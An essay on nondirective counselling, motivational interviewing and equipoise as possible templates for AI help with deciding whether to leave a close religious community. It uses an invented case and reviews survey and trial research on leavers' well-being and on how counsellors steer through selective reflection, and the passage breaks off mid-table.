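# Nondirective Counselling Techniques for AI Help with the Decision to Leave a Community

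## The decision to leave, and three meanings of neutral help

Nondirective counselling is counselling in which the client, not the counsellor, sets the direction and makes the decision. The American psychologist Carl Rogers introduced it in the early 1940s, and counsellors have since used it and methods derived from it to help people with choices that an outsider should not make for them. The decision to leave a close religious or family community is one of the harder cases. The person often has real reasons both to leave and to stay, which counsellors call ambivalence, and almost everyone she could ask has a stake in the answer. Her relatives want her to stay, and friends who have already left may want company. More people now take personal questions to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A language model has no family ties to the community, but its answers may still push her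 toward one choice.

Three counselling techniques could serve as templates for that kind of help. Motivational interviewing helps people resolve ambivalence, usually by drawing out their own reasons for a particular change. The decisional balance helps people list and weigh the gains and losses of each option, with equal attention to both sides. Autonomy-supportive questioning helps people act for reasons they endorse themselves, whether they choose independence or loyalty. Whether any of these is neutral depends on what "neutral" means and on what the person has to decide.

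### What Dana has to decide

Dana, an invented example, is 29. She has lost part of her faith, works in a relative's shop, loves her family, and belongs to a community that limits contact with those who leave. "Should I leave?" contains several questions, and their answers may conflict. She may no longer believe a doctrine but still want to live among people who do. She may want to leave but be unable to bear seeing her mother only twice a year. Because she works for a relative, she could lose her wages as well as her place in the congregation. A member who rents from another member could also lose a home, and a married member may have to consider the marriage and custody of children.

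The best numbers on how these matters are connected come from *Leaving a covenantal religion* (Engelman, Milstein and colleagues, 2020), which surveyed 206 former Orthodox Jews, about three quarters of them from Haredi (strictly Orthodox) groups. Most (87%) said they left because they no longer believed the teachings. When they left, 38% had only the education of a yeshiva (a religious academy) or a girls' school, which makes outside work hard to find. At the time of the survey, half had satisfactory or close relations with their religious relatives, about a quarter had mixed or merely civil ones, and about 26% had bad relations or none. Most of those with children (83%) got on well with them, but 22% of the fathers had no relationship with their children at all, while no mother reported that.

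Many people choose something between staying and leaving. Dana could put off the decision for a year and save money. She could also keep her doubts to herself, attend only weddings and funerals, or move to a milder branch of the same tradition. In the survey by Engelman and colleagues, nearly a third of respondents belonged to a non-Orthodox form of Judaism, and about half of all respondents still went to services at least once or twice a year. Pratezina (2021), in *Disciples by Default*, describes a wider range of choices in the Worldwide Church of God, the American sect in which she grew up. When its leaders dropped the founder's distinctive doctrines in the 1990s, some members who objected joined one of hundreds of splinter groups, some worshipped at home, and others stayed, hoping the church would correct itself.

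Each of these arrangements has drawbacks. By delaying, Dana keeps her wages and the family dinners, but she may marry or have children in the meantime, and she would then lose more by leaving. Keeping her doubts private means hiding them from people she loves. A strict community may treat a move to the milder branch the same as any other departure.

### What members have, and what leavers lose and gain

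Dana already has a lot. *Hope and Resilience During a Pandemic Among Three Cultural Groups in Israel* describes ultra-Orthodox communities as having very high social capital by Israeli standards, with family, community and a wider religious public giving each member practical and spiritual support but also demanding conformity. According to *Helping Across Boundaries*, Haredim lead the volunteering in Israel's charities, and most young Haredi men in one study of national civic service preferred to serve inside their own community, where they felt secure and at home. The community is also among the country's poorer groups because of large families, limited secular schooling and low employment. Pratezina, who left her church in her early twenties, describes her childhood there as largely positive and says the church will always feel like home.

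Gallup also found benefits in a survey of more than 676,000 American interviews. The very religious had higher well-being in every major faith, after controlling for demographic and regional differences. Among Jews, Mormons and other non-Christians, however, the moderately religious did no better than the nonreligious. But the survey compares different people at one moment. The moderately religious may be leaving, joining, or content in a relaxed congregation, and unhappy members who have left no longer lower the average for the very religious.

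People who have left a religion look worse off on average. *Leaving my religion* (Fenelon and Danielsen, 2016) pooled four decades of a large American survey and found that leavers had poorer health and lower well-being than both people who had stayed affiliated and people who had never had a religion. Differences in how often people attended services accounted for the gap, which suggests that losing company matters more than losing doctrine. *Religious Disaffiliation and Loneliness* (Survey Center on American Life, 2022) reports that 39% of former evangelical Protestants feel lonely or isolated all or most of the time. The gap between members and leavers seems wider in demanding groups. Engelman and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis by Scheitle and Adamczyk in which members of strict, exclusive religions reported better health than members of less demanding ones, while people who left the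 strict religions reported worse health than people who left the others.

Two large studies that followed people over time make it doubtful that leaving did the damage, at least for ordinary churches. *Health trajectories of individuals who quit active religious attendance* (Jokela and Laakasuo, 2023) used data on 6,592 Americans from four long-running cohorts who had attended services at least monthly and then stopped. It tracked depressive symptoms, general health, smoking, drinking and other measures for up to ten years before and ten years after they stopped. None of these measures worsened faster after people stopped, and the unfavourable trends had begun while they were still attending.

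Reini, Kolk and Saarela (2025), in *Religious switching and mental disorders in young adulthood*, used better data, from Finnish registers covering 1,060,280 people born between 1986 and 2003, and reached a slightly different answer. They looked for a first spell of sickness benefit for a mental disorder, which requires a doctor's certificate. Compared with Lutherans who stayed Lutheran, those who left for no religion had a 54% higher rate of such spells. But the rate was also 44% higher among people who had never been affiliated and remained so, and 53% higher among people who joined the Lutheran church from no religion. The group closest to Dana's case is the smaller denominations, a mixed category that includes the strict ones. Members who stayed had a rate 27% above the Lutheran baseline, and those who left for no religion had a rate 83% above it. Among people who switched, the rate rose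 more steeply in the years before the switch than afterwards, though it did not fall back. Reini and colleagues suspect that an accumulation of hard events contributes to both the illness and the switch, and that causation may run both ways.

*Religious attendance after elevated depressive symptoms* reports that churchgoers whose symptoms rose kept attending as much as before, or more. So there is also evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that depressed people drop out.

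None of these studies separates out the effect of shunning. Dana could lose her job and her mother's phone calls, whereas an American who stops attending church monthly may lose only a Sunday habit. The evidence on losses like Dana's comes mostly from interviews. *Living Between Two Different Worlds* (Björkmark, Nynäs and Koskinen, 2021) reports interviews with 18 Finns who had left groups such as the Jehovah's Witnesses and the Laestadians, a Lutheran revival movement. Fourteen had left voluntarily and four had been expelled. Some had lost all their friends and relatives at once and described ceasing to exist to members, while others were excluded more quietly, without an announcement. Fear of hell and guilt towards parents continued after they left, but they also described joy, relief and a new sense of their own strength. *Grieving the Living* (Ransom, Monk and Heim, 2021) draws on interviews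 with six former Jehovah's Witnesses and links ostracism to poorer mental health, with some sign that a sense of having chosen to leave and new friends, often online, softened the effect.

In the survey by Engelman and colleagues, 59% of leavers said they had got what they left for, 30% said they somewhat had, and 11% said they had not. The last group was markedly more stressed and lonelier than the first. People who had left because of distress inside the community, such as family dysfunction or abuse, also reported lower well-being afterwards, whereas leaving for the attractions of outside life made no measurable difference.

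### Doubters who stay, and who answers the surveys

Staying is not necessarily best for a doubter. May (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, used an American survey that followed the same people over time to compare those who had dropped out of religion, those who had considered dropping out but stayed, and those who had been steadily religious or steadily not. Those who had considered leaving but stayed had the most depressive symptoms and the largest increase over time. May's explanation is that a firm identity, religious or secular, protects people. As he acknowledged to PsyPost, a psychology news site, his measure was limited to three questions about feeling depressed, hopeless and worthless. Patrick, Bernstein and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Religious Doubt and Well-Being over Time*, followed doubters for two years and found that doubt was associated with a different level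 of well-being but did not affect how it changed over time. So wavering may harm well-being, or people who are already low may waver more. May's respondents also came from the general population, where a person can stop attending without losing their family.

Someone could cite real studies to frighten Dana into either staying or leaving.

The way researchers recruit former members biases the results further. Engelman and colleagues wrote to the mailing lists of organisations that support people who have left Orthodox Judaism, posted in Facebook groups for former members, and asked participants to pass the survey on. Björkmark and colleagues recruited mainly through a Finnish association for victims of religion and included only people whose departure had caused them difficulties. Both methods miss people who left quietly and have not thought about it since. They also miss people who regretted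 leaving and went back, which probably inflates the 59% who got what they wanted. The direction of the bias in the well-being results is harder to guess, because support groups attract people in pain but also give them friends. Neither study had a comparison group of members who stayed, so the low points in the data cannot be attributed to leaving or to the community.

Published memoirs reach far more readers than the surveys do, but they pass through another filter. Pratezina recalls a television reporter at a party who grew visibly disappointed as she described her upbringing, because there was nothing lurid in it. Several well-qualified therapists had made a related mistake. They meant well, but they decided what her story was before she told it and treated her as a "brainwashed" cult member, a description she did not recognise.

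### Rogers and nondirective counselling

Rogers had reason to distrust that kind of help. He grew up in a strict Protestant family, entered a seminary and left it for psychology. His *Counseling and Psychotherapy* (1942) contrasted a new method with the usual practice of the time, in which the counsellor diagnosed the problem, asked pointed questions, supplied information and argued for a solution. Rogers thought advice fails because independent clients reject it to protect their integrity and dependent clients become more dependent. He also thought clients have a moral right to choose their own goals, including ones the counsellor would not have chosen for them.

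The client starts wherever she likes. The counsellor listens for the feeling in what she says and gives its meaning back in a short statement called a reflection. He does not advise, praise or argue. The client then corrects him or goes further, and his next reflection follows from that. Suppose Dana says that she felt nothing during the last service, and then her grandmother took her hand. A fair reflection would be that the service did not move her but her grandmother's gesture did. "So you no longer believe" would also sound like listening, but it leaves out the moment with her grandmother.

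Rogers later put less weight on technique. He renamed the approach client-centred therapy, and in 1957 he argued that change depends on the counsellor's attitudes: genuineness, unconditional acceptance, and an accurate understanding of the client's point of view. Other counsellors developed a narrower idea, equipoise, for clients facing a specific choice. A counsellor using equipoise deliberately decides not to influence which option the client takes.

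In 1966 Charles Truax, who had worked with Rogers, analysed recordings of one long and successful therapy that Rogers had conducted. Rogers responded with more warmth and empathy to some kinds of talk than to others, and the kinds he favoured tended to become more frequent. This was one client and one therapist, and talk can change for other reasons, but the finding casts doubt on the claim that reflection only repeats what the client says without influencing her.

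### Neutral aim, neutral procedure, neutral effect

The word "neutral" covers three separate things. A helper has a neutral aim if he wants no particular outcome. His procedure is neutral if it gives both sides equal attention, with as many questions about staying as about leaving, put with the same warmth and followed up as far. One can check this, more or less, with a transcript and a stopwatch. The effect is neutral if the help does not shift the decision in one direction, and no transcript can establish that. It takes a comparison across many people in Dana's position:

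P(leave | help) = P(leave | no help)

In words, the share who leave after the help equals the share who would have left without it. Individuals may still change their minds, provided the changes cancel out.

A helper can easily achieve the first two kinds of neutrality without the third. A counsellor with no view about Dana's future might give her ten minutes to talk about staying and ten to talk about leaving. Dana spends the first ten on her grandmother, her wages and the singing, reasons she has known and given for years. She then says aloud for the first time that she wants to study and that the prayers no longer mean anything to her. Now that another person has heard these thoughts, she goes home closer to leaving than when she came. If 40 in 100 people like Dana would have left unaided and 55 leave after such a session (invented figures), the counsellor has been fair in aim and procedure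 but has still steered them. Steering here means moving someone toward one option by what one says, asks, selects or leaves out, intentionally or not.

The same twenty minutes could have the opposite effect. If a person can picture the lost job and the unanswered phone calls in detail but can hardly picture life outside, equal time may leave fear dominant, and the 40 might fall to 30.

The phrase "without the help" also poses a difficulty, because Dana would still be influenced by others without it. She hears the community's case every week, and perhaps former members' case online. A conversation that weakened the influence of either would change how many people leave and so fail the test of neutral effect, though some of those people might be glad of it afterwards.

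## Motivational interviewing and the direction built into it

In motivational interviewing, the counsellor deliberately gives one side of a decision more attention than the other. The American psychologist William Miller first described the method in 1983 as a way of talking with problem drinkers, and he developed it with Stephen Rollnick, a psychologist at Cardiff University. Miller and Rollnick (2023), in *Motivational Interviewing*, define it as a way of talking with people about change and growth that strengthens their own motivation and commitment. They compare the counsellor to a hired guide, who neither decides where the traveller goes nor merely follows.

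The method keeps much of what Rogers taught, including acceptance and careful listening, but it adds a direction. The counsellor listens for change talk, anything the client says in favour of a particular change, and tries to draw out more of it. He respects sustain talk, anything she says in favour of keeping things as they are, but tries not to prompt more. When the client drinks too much, the clinic, the counsellor and often the client agree that less drinking would be better, but nobody has settled what would be better for Dana.

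### How a session runs

SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a manual from the US federal agency for substance use and mental health, divides motivational interviewing into four overlapping processes (engaging, focusing, evoking and planning). The examples about Dana below are adapted from the manual's, which are about alcohol and drugs.

Engaging means building enough trust for the client to talk freely, and the counsellor uses four skills to do it. He asks open questions, which she cannot answer with a yes or no, such as "What have the last few months been like?" He offers affirmations, which name a strength or an effort and begin with "you" to keep the attention on her. He makes reflections, ideally two or three for each question, which either repeat what she said or guess at what she meant. He offers a guess as a statement and drops it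 if she corrects him. He also gives summaries, which gather several of her statements, and asks whether he has left anything out.

The manual warns against arguing, playing the expert and pressing labels on people. A drinker tends to defend himself when someone calls him an "alcoholic", and Dana might do the same if someone tells her that she grew up in a cult or that she is going through a phase.

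The counsellor is already making choices at this stage. She can reward Dana for doubting by saying "It took courage to say that aloud", or for loyalty by saying "You have gone on looking after your grandmother through all of this". Both are proper affirmations and may be true.

Focusing means agreeing on a topic and then on a specific behaviour to change. In one of the manual's examples, a client, Marla, describes hangovers and a warning from her supervisor. The counsellor asks what she would like to change about her drinking, she says she should stop for a while, and he asks permission to make that the goal. He cannot skip this step because no statement counts as change talk until they have named a target.

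In evoking, the core of the method, the counsellor asks questions that people naturally answer with reasons for the change. He may ask Dana what worries her most about her present situation, or how her life might look in five years if she left. He may also ask her to rate the importance of leaving from 0 to 10. If she says 6, he asks why she did not say 3, because she will answer with reasons to leave. Asking why she did not say 9 would bring out reasons to stay.

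The counsellor also looks for conflicts between what Dana does and what she values. According to SAMHSA, this fails if he focuses only on a conflict with outside pressure, such as from a family or an employer. The distinction is hard to apply to Dana because her mother's wishes put pressure on her, but she also loves her mother. Miller and Rollnick acknowledge that in some cultures a person's sense of self depends closely on the well-being of family or community, so autonomy may extend beyond the individual. If the counsellor treats "I don't want to hurt my mother" as outside pressure, he discounts one of Dana's own reasons.

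Planning starts when the client is ready to discuss how to make the change, and starting too early can weaken the client's commitment. Miller, Yahne and Tonigan (2003), in *Motivational Interviewing in Drug Abuse Services*, randomly assigned 152 outpatients and 56 inpatients to a single session of motivational interviewing or none, and found no effect on drug use. Their manual required each session to end with a plan, whether or not the client was ready. Miller and Rollnick (2009), in *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, describe a later analysis of the clients' speech. In about two thirds of the clients, commitment grew stronger during the session, and as a group they abstained almost completely over the following year. In the others, commitment dropped to zero just as the planning began, and they continued to use drugs often, though about half as often as before.

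### Seven kinds of change talk, and which change

SAMHSA sorts change talk into seven kinds. Clients who express desire, ability, reasons or need are preparing for a change. Clients who express commitment, activation (readiness to act) or steps already taken are closer to making it. The categories describe the form of a statement, whichever change it favours. The table shows what Dana might say, first with leaving as the target change and then with recommitting to the community.

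| Kind | The change is leaving | The change is recommitting |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | "I want to live where I don't have to pretend." | "I want to feel part of it again." |
| Ability | "I could manage on an outside wage." | "I could find someone here to be honest with." |
| Reasons | "I'd be able to study." | "I'd be closer to my sisters." |
| Need | "I have to stop lying to people I love." | "I have to stop drifting away from my mother." |
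| Commitment | "I'm going to move out by spring." | "I'm going to give it a proper year." |
| Activation | "I'm ready to look at flats." | "I'm ready to talk to my father about it." |
| Taking steps | "I opened my own bank account." | "I went to the service last week." |

The right-hand column is somewhat contrived because staying is not a change. To use the method in favour of staying, a counsellor has to name something Dana would do differently, such as going back to weekly services.

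Suppose Dana says, "I can't say the prayers and mean them, but I can't picture the holidays without my family." If the target is leaving, the part about the prayers is change talk and the part about her family is sustain talk, so the counsellor asks when the prayers stopped meaning anything and what it is like to say them now. If the target is recommitting, the labels swap, and he asks who comes for the holidays, who cooks and where she sits. He uses the same method with the same skill and warmth, but steers her the other way. A fidelity score, which rates how closely a conversation follows the technique, could be equally high for both sessions.

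A third possible target is for Dana to keep coming to the family table but stop reciting the prayers. Both parts of her sentence then become reasons for the change, and the counsellor would be pushing her toward a compromise. That may suit her, or it may only put off a choice she would rather make.

So the most consequential step for Dana may be focusing, though it looks like a formality. SAMHSA says that the client, the counsellor and the setting all influence the direction of the conversation, and that people who enter a treatment programme know they will be discussing alcohol or drugs. If Dana goes to an organisation for former members, or to a clergyman, the setting may have partly determined the target of the conversation before she speaks.

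### Reflecting Dana's sentence

Here are three reflections that a counsellor could give in reply to Dana's remark.

- One that favours leaving: "You can't keep saying words you no longer mean."
- One that favours staying: "The holidays wouldn't be the holidays without your family."
- A two-sided one: "You can't picture the holidays without your family, and you can't say the prayers and mean them."

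Each of the first two accurately reflects half of what Dana said. The word "keep" in the first also suggests that something has to stop, which she did not say. She can correct either one, but she is more likely to continue from the half she has just heard.

The two-sided reflection includes everything Dana said but still steers the conversation. SAMHSA advises counsellors to join the two halves with "and", because "but" would play down the first half, and to put the change talk second, because the second half is easier to respond to. Dana put her family last, after a "but". The counsellor reversed her order, so the conversation now continues from the prayers. If he had kept her order, it would have continued from her family, which a counsellor working toward recommitment would want.

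No order is neutral, but a counsellor can weaken the effect by varying the order over the session, or by following the reflection with "Which of those would you like to say more about?" He can also notice that Dana has not mentioned leaving, and say "You want the holidays with your family, and you want to be honest there." This keeps both of her concerns without assuming that she must give one up.

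When Dana offers plain sustain talk, the counsellor can use several techniques from the manual to acknowledge it and move on. Suppose the target is leaving and she says, "I couldn't do that to my mother." He can accept this for the moment with a simple reflection: "Right now you can't see yourself hurting her." He can use an amplified reflection, overstating her point without sarcasm so that she may retreat from it: "Nothing in your own life could ever matter as much as that." Or he can reframe what she said by giving it another meaning: "You care enough about her to want to tell her in a way she could bear." The reframe turns her reason for staying into a question about how to leave, without telling her so.

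A counsellor might also say, "It's up to you, and no one can decide this for you." The manual lists this as a response to sustain talk (a client's arguments against change), because people who feel free to choose may choose change over the status quo. The statement is therefore meant to encourage change, even though it sounds entirely nondirective.

Summaries add to the effect. SAMHSA points out that a client hears her change talk once when she says it, again when the counsellor reflects it, and a third time in the summary. When summarising mixed feelings, the counsellor acknowledges the sustain talk but highlights the change talk. Dana could agree with every sentence of such a summary and still leave thinking she leans further towards one choice than she did when she arrived.

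### The evidence for the causal chain

Miller and Rollnick's explanation of how the method works has two links:

counsellor's choices → change talk / (change talk + sustain talk) → behaviour

The counsellor's questions and reflections raise the share of change talk in what the client says, which makes the change more likely. Miller and Rollnick describe clients as talking themselves into change.

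The most detailed evidence on the first link comes from *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, a study of 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia. The researchers classified more than 6,000 statements by therapists and more than 6,000 by patients, then counted how often each type followed another. After a therapist asked about not taking medication, the patient's next statement was sustain talk (against taking it) 58% of the time and change talk (in favour) 8%. After a question about both sides, it was change talk 36% of the time and sustain talk 19%. When therapists reflected one side, patients usually continued on that side.

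Asking about both sides of a decision does not guarantee balanced answers. These therapists were trying to increase adherence, and their questions that mentioned both sides still drew almost twice as much change talk as sustain talk. The patients may have leaned that way already, or they may have gathered from the rest of the conversation which answer was welcome.

The first link looks weaker across many studies. *A meta-analysis of motivational interviewing process* (2018) pooled 36 primary studies with 3,025 participants. As summarised in *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV*, counsellors who used more of the method's skills heard much more change talk, but they also heard considerably more sustain talk, which the theory does not predict. The proportion of counsellor behaviour that fitted the method had only a small association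 with the proportion of change talk. Advising, confronting and directing were associated with more sustain talk but not with more change talk. *Dairy veterinarians' skills in motivational interviewing are linked to client verbal behavior* found a similar pattern. More skilled vets heard more change talk from their clients, but the results for sustain talk and for the ratio of change talk to sustain talk were inconclusive.

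One plausible reason is that good listening gets people talking, and ambivalent people have plenty to say on both sides. Dana might give a skilled counsellor more reasons both to leave and to stay than she would give a clumsy one.

On the second link, the meta-analysis found that the amount of change talk did not predict what people later did, but more sustain talk predicted somewhat worse outcomes. The proportion of change talk also predicted outcomes. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes a study of 54 recorded sessions with homeless adolescents who used alcohol or drugs. The adolescents rarely said that they did not want to change or could not, less than once in five minutes on average, but such statements strongly predicted less abstinence one and three months later. Reasons for change predicted fewer days of drug use at one month, while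 commitment language predicted nothing. This last result contrasts with the drug trial, in which growing commitment accompanied abstinence. Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019), in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, likewise concluded that the kinds of change talk and sustain talk differ in how well they predict outcomes.

Most of this evidence is correlational, and the second link, from change talk to behaviour, is more open to another explanation. A person who is about to quit drinking will give more reasons for quitting, whatever the counsellor does, and will then quit. Her words would predict her behaviour without causing it. In experiments where counsellors deliberately varied their approach, clients produced more change talk when counsellors used the method. This supports the first link but does not settle whether change talk causes people to change.

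In a simple model where the counsellor affects behaviour only through the client's talk, the total effect is the counsellor's effect on the talk multiplied by the talk's effect on behaviour. If each had a strength of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 (invented figures), the total effect would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Selective reflection may therefore change what Dana says next a good deal but have little effect on her eventual decision. The method could also work in another way, such as through the experience of being taken seriously, although the 2018 meta-analysis found no support for the relational part of the theory, which credits the counsellor's empathy and attitude.

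### A trial against nondirective listening

Randomised trials test whether motivational interviewing changes what people do, without explaining how it works. The most useful one here is *A randomized controlled trial of motivational enhancement therapy (MET)* (Sellman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2001). Motivational enhancement therapy combines motivational interviewing with feedback from an assessment. At a public clinic in Christchurch, New Zealand, patients with mild to moderate alcohol dependence all had one session of feedback and education. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four sessions of motivational enhancement, four sessions of nondirective reflective listening, or no further counselling. Six months after treatment, an interviewer who did not know which group each patient was in collected results from 122 people.

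The main measure was heavy drinking, which meant ten or more standard drinks on at least six occasions during the follow-up period.

| Group | Drinking heavily at six months |
|---|---|
| Motivational enhancement | 42.9% |
| Nondirective reflective listening | 62.5% |
| No further counselling | 65.0% |

The difference was statistically significant (p = .04), though the groups did not differ in general personal and social functioning. Both counselled groups had four sessions with an attentive listener, so the counsellor's direction is a likely reason for the gap of about 20 points between them.

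Nondirective listening had a nearly neutral effect, at 62.5% against 65.0% without it. This disappointed anyone who hoped it would reduce drinking, but it has different implications for Dana's case. With roughly 40 people in each group, however, the margin of error on that gap is about 20 points either way, so listening could have had a sizeable effect in either direction. These patients had also come to an alcohol clinic and sat through a session about their drinking, which gave even the nondirective sessions a topic and perhaps a preferred answer.

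Adamson and Sellman (2008), in *Five-year outcomes of alcohol-dependent persons treated with motivational enhancement*, traced 77 of the patients nearly five years after treatment. Heavy drinking in the whole sample had fallen from 51% at six months to 25%. The three groups no longer differed, because the others had caught up with the patients who received motivational enhancement, who had kept their gains. The method seems to have brought forward a change that many would have made anyway.

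A drinker loses nothing by changing sooner, but for Dana the timing is part of the choice. If she leaves this year instead of in three years, she may leave without savings or a qualification, and before a grandmother's death. If she recommits this year, she may marry sooner. Even a method that only hurried her decision could therefore change her life a great deal.

Other trials suggest that motivational interviewing shifts people modestly on average. Lundahl, Kunz and colleagues pooled 119 studies of the method for substance use, diet, exercise, gambling and other targets. Compared with weak alternatives such as no treatment, its average effect was 0.28 standard deviations, which puts the average person who received it ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Compared with other specific treatments, the effect was 0.09 and not statistically significant. None of these targets resembles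 the decision to leave a community, and people with strong reasons on both sides may be easier or harder to move than these averages suggest.

### Truax and selective listening in Rogers's sessions

Miller and Rollnick write that deliberately reinforcing some kinds of client speech was anathema to Rogers. They add that Truax's 1966 findings suggest Rogers was doing it himself.

Truax could build on the "hm-hm" experiments of the 1950s and 1960s, which *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus* describes. In these experiments, an experimenter's small sounds of approval changed what people talked about and how they talked. For his own study, Truax had psychologists rate nine kinds of client behaviour in excerpts from Rogers's sessions, and how warm, empathic or directive Rogers was in response. Rogers's responses varied systematically with five of the nine behaviours, including insight and a style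 of speaking like his own. Four of those five changed over the course of the therapy in the direction expected if his responses had reinforced them.

A single client's progress cannot show that reinforcement caused it. *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus* also criticizes early laboratory researchers for deciding in advance what would count as a reinforcer and taking little account of who was giving it to whom. A murmur from a trusted therapist may have quite a different effect from a stranger's murmur in a laboratory. Later studies corrected these faults in the early work.

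Defenders of nondirective counselling have a more basic objection, though they usually raise it in defence of the general approach rather than in reply to Truax. Wilkins argues that critics mistake nondirectivity for passively and mechanically repeating what the client says, whereas empathic responding requires much more. *what it really means to be non directive*, from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), cites a distinction from Moon and Rice. A therapist may expect some process of change without being invested in a particular outcome for the client. On that view, Rogers's warmer response to insight does not make him directive, because he had no plan for what the client should conclude.

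Two American therapists, David Cain and Barry Grant, had a related dispute about nondirectiveness. *非指示性に関するCainとGrantの論争* (2015), a Japanese review of their exchange by 中田, 今林 and colleagues, recounts Cain's view that a therapist who insists on being nondirective when it does not help a particular client is no longer centred on that client. Grant replied that Cain was treating nondirectiveness as a way to produce growth. For Grant, it is a principled way of respecting the client as she is, whatever the result. Cain answered that this idea of respect is itself the therapist's assumption, and that nobody knows whether it is good for the client.

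These replies defend the counsellor's aim fairly well, but they do not show that his effect is neutral. Grant's position does not require a neutral effect, since he does not judge respect by its results, but Dana has to live with the effect. The talk that Rogers favoured was not about leaving or staying. Still, a counsellor who responds warmly to insight and to a personal, searching way of speaking might respond more to "I have started to wonder what I believe" than to "We have always kept this day", and so favour leaving without thinking about it. That is a conjecture, but anyone could check it against recordings.

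Miller and Rollnick draw a different lesson from the same finding. In client-centred work the client does most of the talking, so the counsellor has to select what to reflect, ask about and summarise. They say the traditional guidance was only to attend to feelings. Motivational interviewing gives the counsellor an explicit rule for selecting. This has an advantage over an unnoticed habit because a supervisor or the client can ask which way the rule steers the conversation.

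### The charge of manipulation

Motivational interviewing (MI) has an explicit rule for steering conversations, which leaves it open to the charge of manipulation. Miller and Rollnick reply that if a person has no motivation of her own to make a change, "MI cannot manufacture it." The counsellor draws out arguments the client already has, and the client makes the choice. They also require that the change be in the client's own interest, and would consider it unethical to use the method to sell a product, fill beds in a private clinic or obtain consent to take part in research. In 2023 they acknowledged that some practitioners have used some of the skills for their own ends.

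The defence holds for a client with no wish to change. If Dana's contented sister had the same session about leaving, the counsellor would ask what troubled her about the community, hear very little, and have nothing to strengthen. In the drug trial, a third of the clients drew back as soon as the counsellor began to plan, which suggests that people can also resist being hurried.

Dana, by contrast, has strong reasons both to leave and to stay, so a counsellor could steer her without inventing any, just by choosing which of them to develop. One counsellor could spend an hour on her wish to study and her discomfort with the prayers, and another could spend an hour on her grandmother and the holidays. If the first session led her towards leaving and the second towards staying, both counsellors could truthfully say that they had used only her own arguments, but that would not answer the charge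 that they had steered her.

A counsellor also can't choose a target just by requiring that the change serve Dana's own interest. People broadly agree that drinking less is in a heavy drinker's interest, but Dana came to work out whether leaving is in hers. A counsellor who answers that question in order to choose a target has made the central judgement for her.

*Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* separates two meanings of "directive" counselling: pushing a client to think or act in a certain way, and giving structure, such as information and skills. Structure could help Dana, who may want to know what she would need to earn or how others have kept up contact with their families. A counsellor can help with that without favouring either option. Selective reflection is gentler than coercion, but it goes beyond structure because it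 influences how much weight she gives to reasons she already has.

Being open about the target would remove part of the objection. The counsellor in the manual asked Marla's permission before making abstinence the focus. Dana's counsellor could propose asking mainly about her reasons for leaving, and she could refuse or ask him to cover her reasons for staying another day. She would then know about the tilt, though it would still influence her to some extent.

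Miller and Rollnick say they would not use motivational interviewing for a life choice in which the clinician "has no business tipping the balance", such as Dana's, because they designed it to resolve ambivalence in a particular direction. For such choices they consider the decisional balance, which gives equal attention to both sides, entirely appropriate. Motivational interviewing becomes suitable once Dana has made up her own mind. If she decides to leave but keeps putting off the conversation with her father, or decides to return to services but keeps finding reasons to miss them, the counsellor can work in the direction she has chosen.

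## Keeping a neutral aim: organ donation and genetic counselling

A counsellor could use the listening skills of motivational interviewing without steering the client toward a particular choice. To do this, he needs equipoise about what the client chooses. In medical research, equipoise means that doctors do not know which of two treatments is better, but a counsellor in equipoise may well have an opinion, which he tries to keep out of his questions and reflections. He can also limit his equipoise to one question. With Dana, he could be in equipoise about whether she leaves and still openly want her to have somewhere to live.

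The clearest example is counselling for people who have agreed to donate a kidney or part of their liver. In *Research on MI in Equipoise*, Zuckoff and Dew (2012) explain how they adapted motivational interviewing for donors who still had doubts. The surgeon operates on a healthy person who gets no medical benefit, so Zuckoff and Dew believe that any attempt by the counsellor to sway the donor either way "would clearly be unethical."

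### Why donors have doubts

According to figures that Zuckoff and Dew cite, more than 95% of donors say they would donate again, but 24% report significant psychological distress afterwards, 23% financial distress and 12% worse health.

The decision to donate an organ has much in common with Dana's. A donor cannot take the organ back, the transplant may fail, and her closest relationships will change whether or not she donates. Relatives may demand that she donate, or a sick brother may only mention that nobody has come forward yet. Some donors are "black sheep" who hope the gift will make their family forgive them. The sociologist Roberta Simmons found that many donors decide instantly, while others collect information and weigh it. A small group never feel that they made a decision, but continue through the process until they think they have to donate.

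Zuckoff and Dew separate two kinds of ambivalence. A person with acute ambivalence has not yet formed a clear intention to donate, and the transplant programme disqualifies her to protect her. A person with residual ambivalence intends to donate but still has doubts. Simmons measured residual ambivalence with seven questions, each scored from 0 to 3. They include how hard the decision was, whether the donor knew right away that she would donate, and whether she sometimes wishes the patient would get an organ from someone who has died.

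Among 130 kidney donors, ambivalence before surgery correlated with negative attitudes to the donation a year later (r = 0.31), but it accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in those attitudes (0.31² ≈ 0.10). Still, Zuckoff and Dew call residual ambivalence the only consistent predictor of poor psychosocial outcomes. The donor's earlier distress, the type of surgery and even what happened to the recipient did not help predict these outcomes.

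### Two telephone sessions with either answer welcome

The counsellor phones the donor twice, for 30 to 45 minutes each time, after doctors and psychologists have cleared her to donate. He begins by promising that the recipient, the family and the transplant team will learn nothing of what she says, and that the calls will not affect whether she may donate. He then tells her that the goal is for her to feel more at peace with her decision, whatever it is. This goal allows her to become surer about donating or to withdraw, whereas a counsellor at an alcohol clinic would at this point look for a change to work towards.

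Next the counsellor asks the donor how she came to agree. He listens for desire, ability, reasons and need, as in ordinary motivational interviewing, but explores her statements against donating as well as those in favour. If she says, "I want my brother to live, but I lie awake worrying about my children," a counsellor in equipoise asks about both the wish and the worry, whereas one working towards donation would acknowledge the worry and ask more about the brother.

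He also goes through her answers to Simmons's seven questions and explores the ones that showed some ambivalence. This step is probably the least balanced, because most of the questions are about hesitation, so the donor spends more of it on her doubts than on her reasons for donating.

By then the counsellor should have some idea of where she stands, and the session can take one of three paths.

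| What the donor turns out to want | What the counsellor does |
|---|---|
| She wants to donate and thinks it right for her, but has lingering doubts | Leaves equipoise and uses ordinary motivational interviewing to strengthen her commitment to donating |
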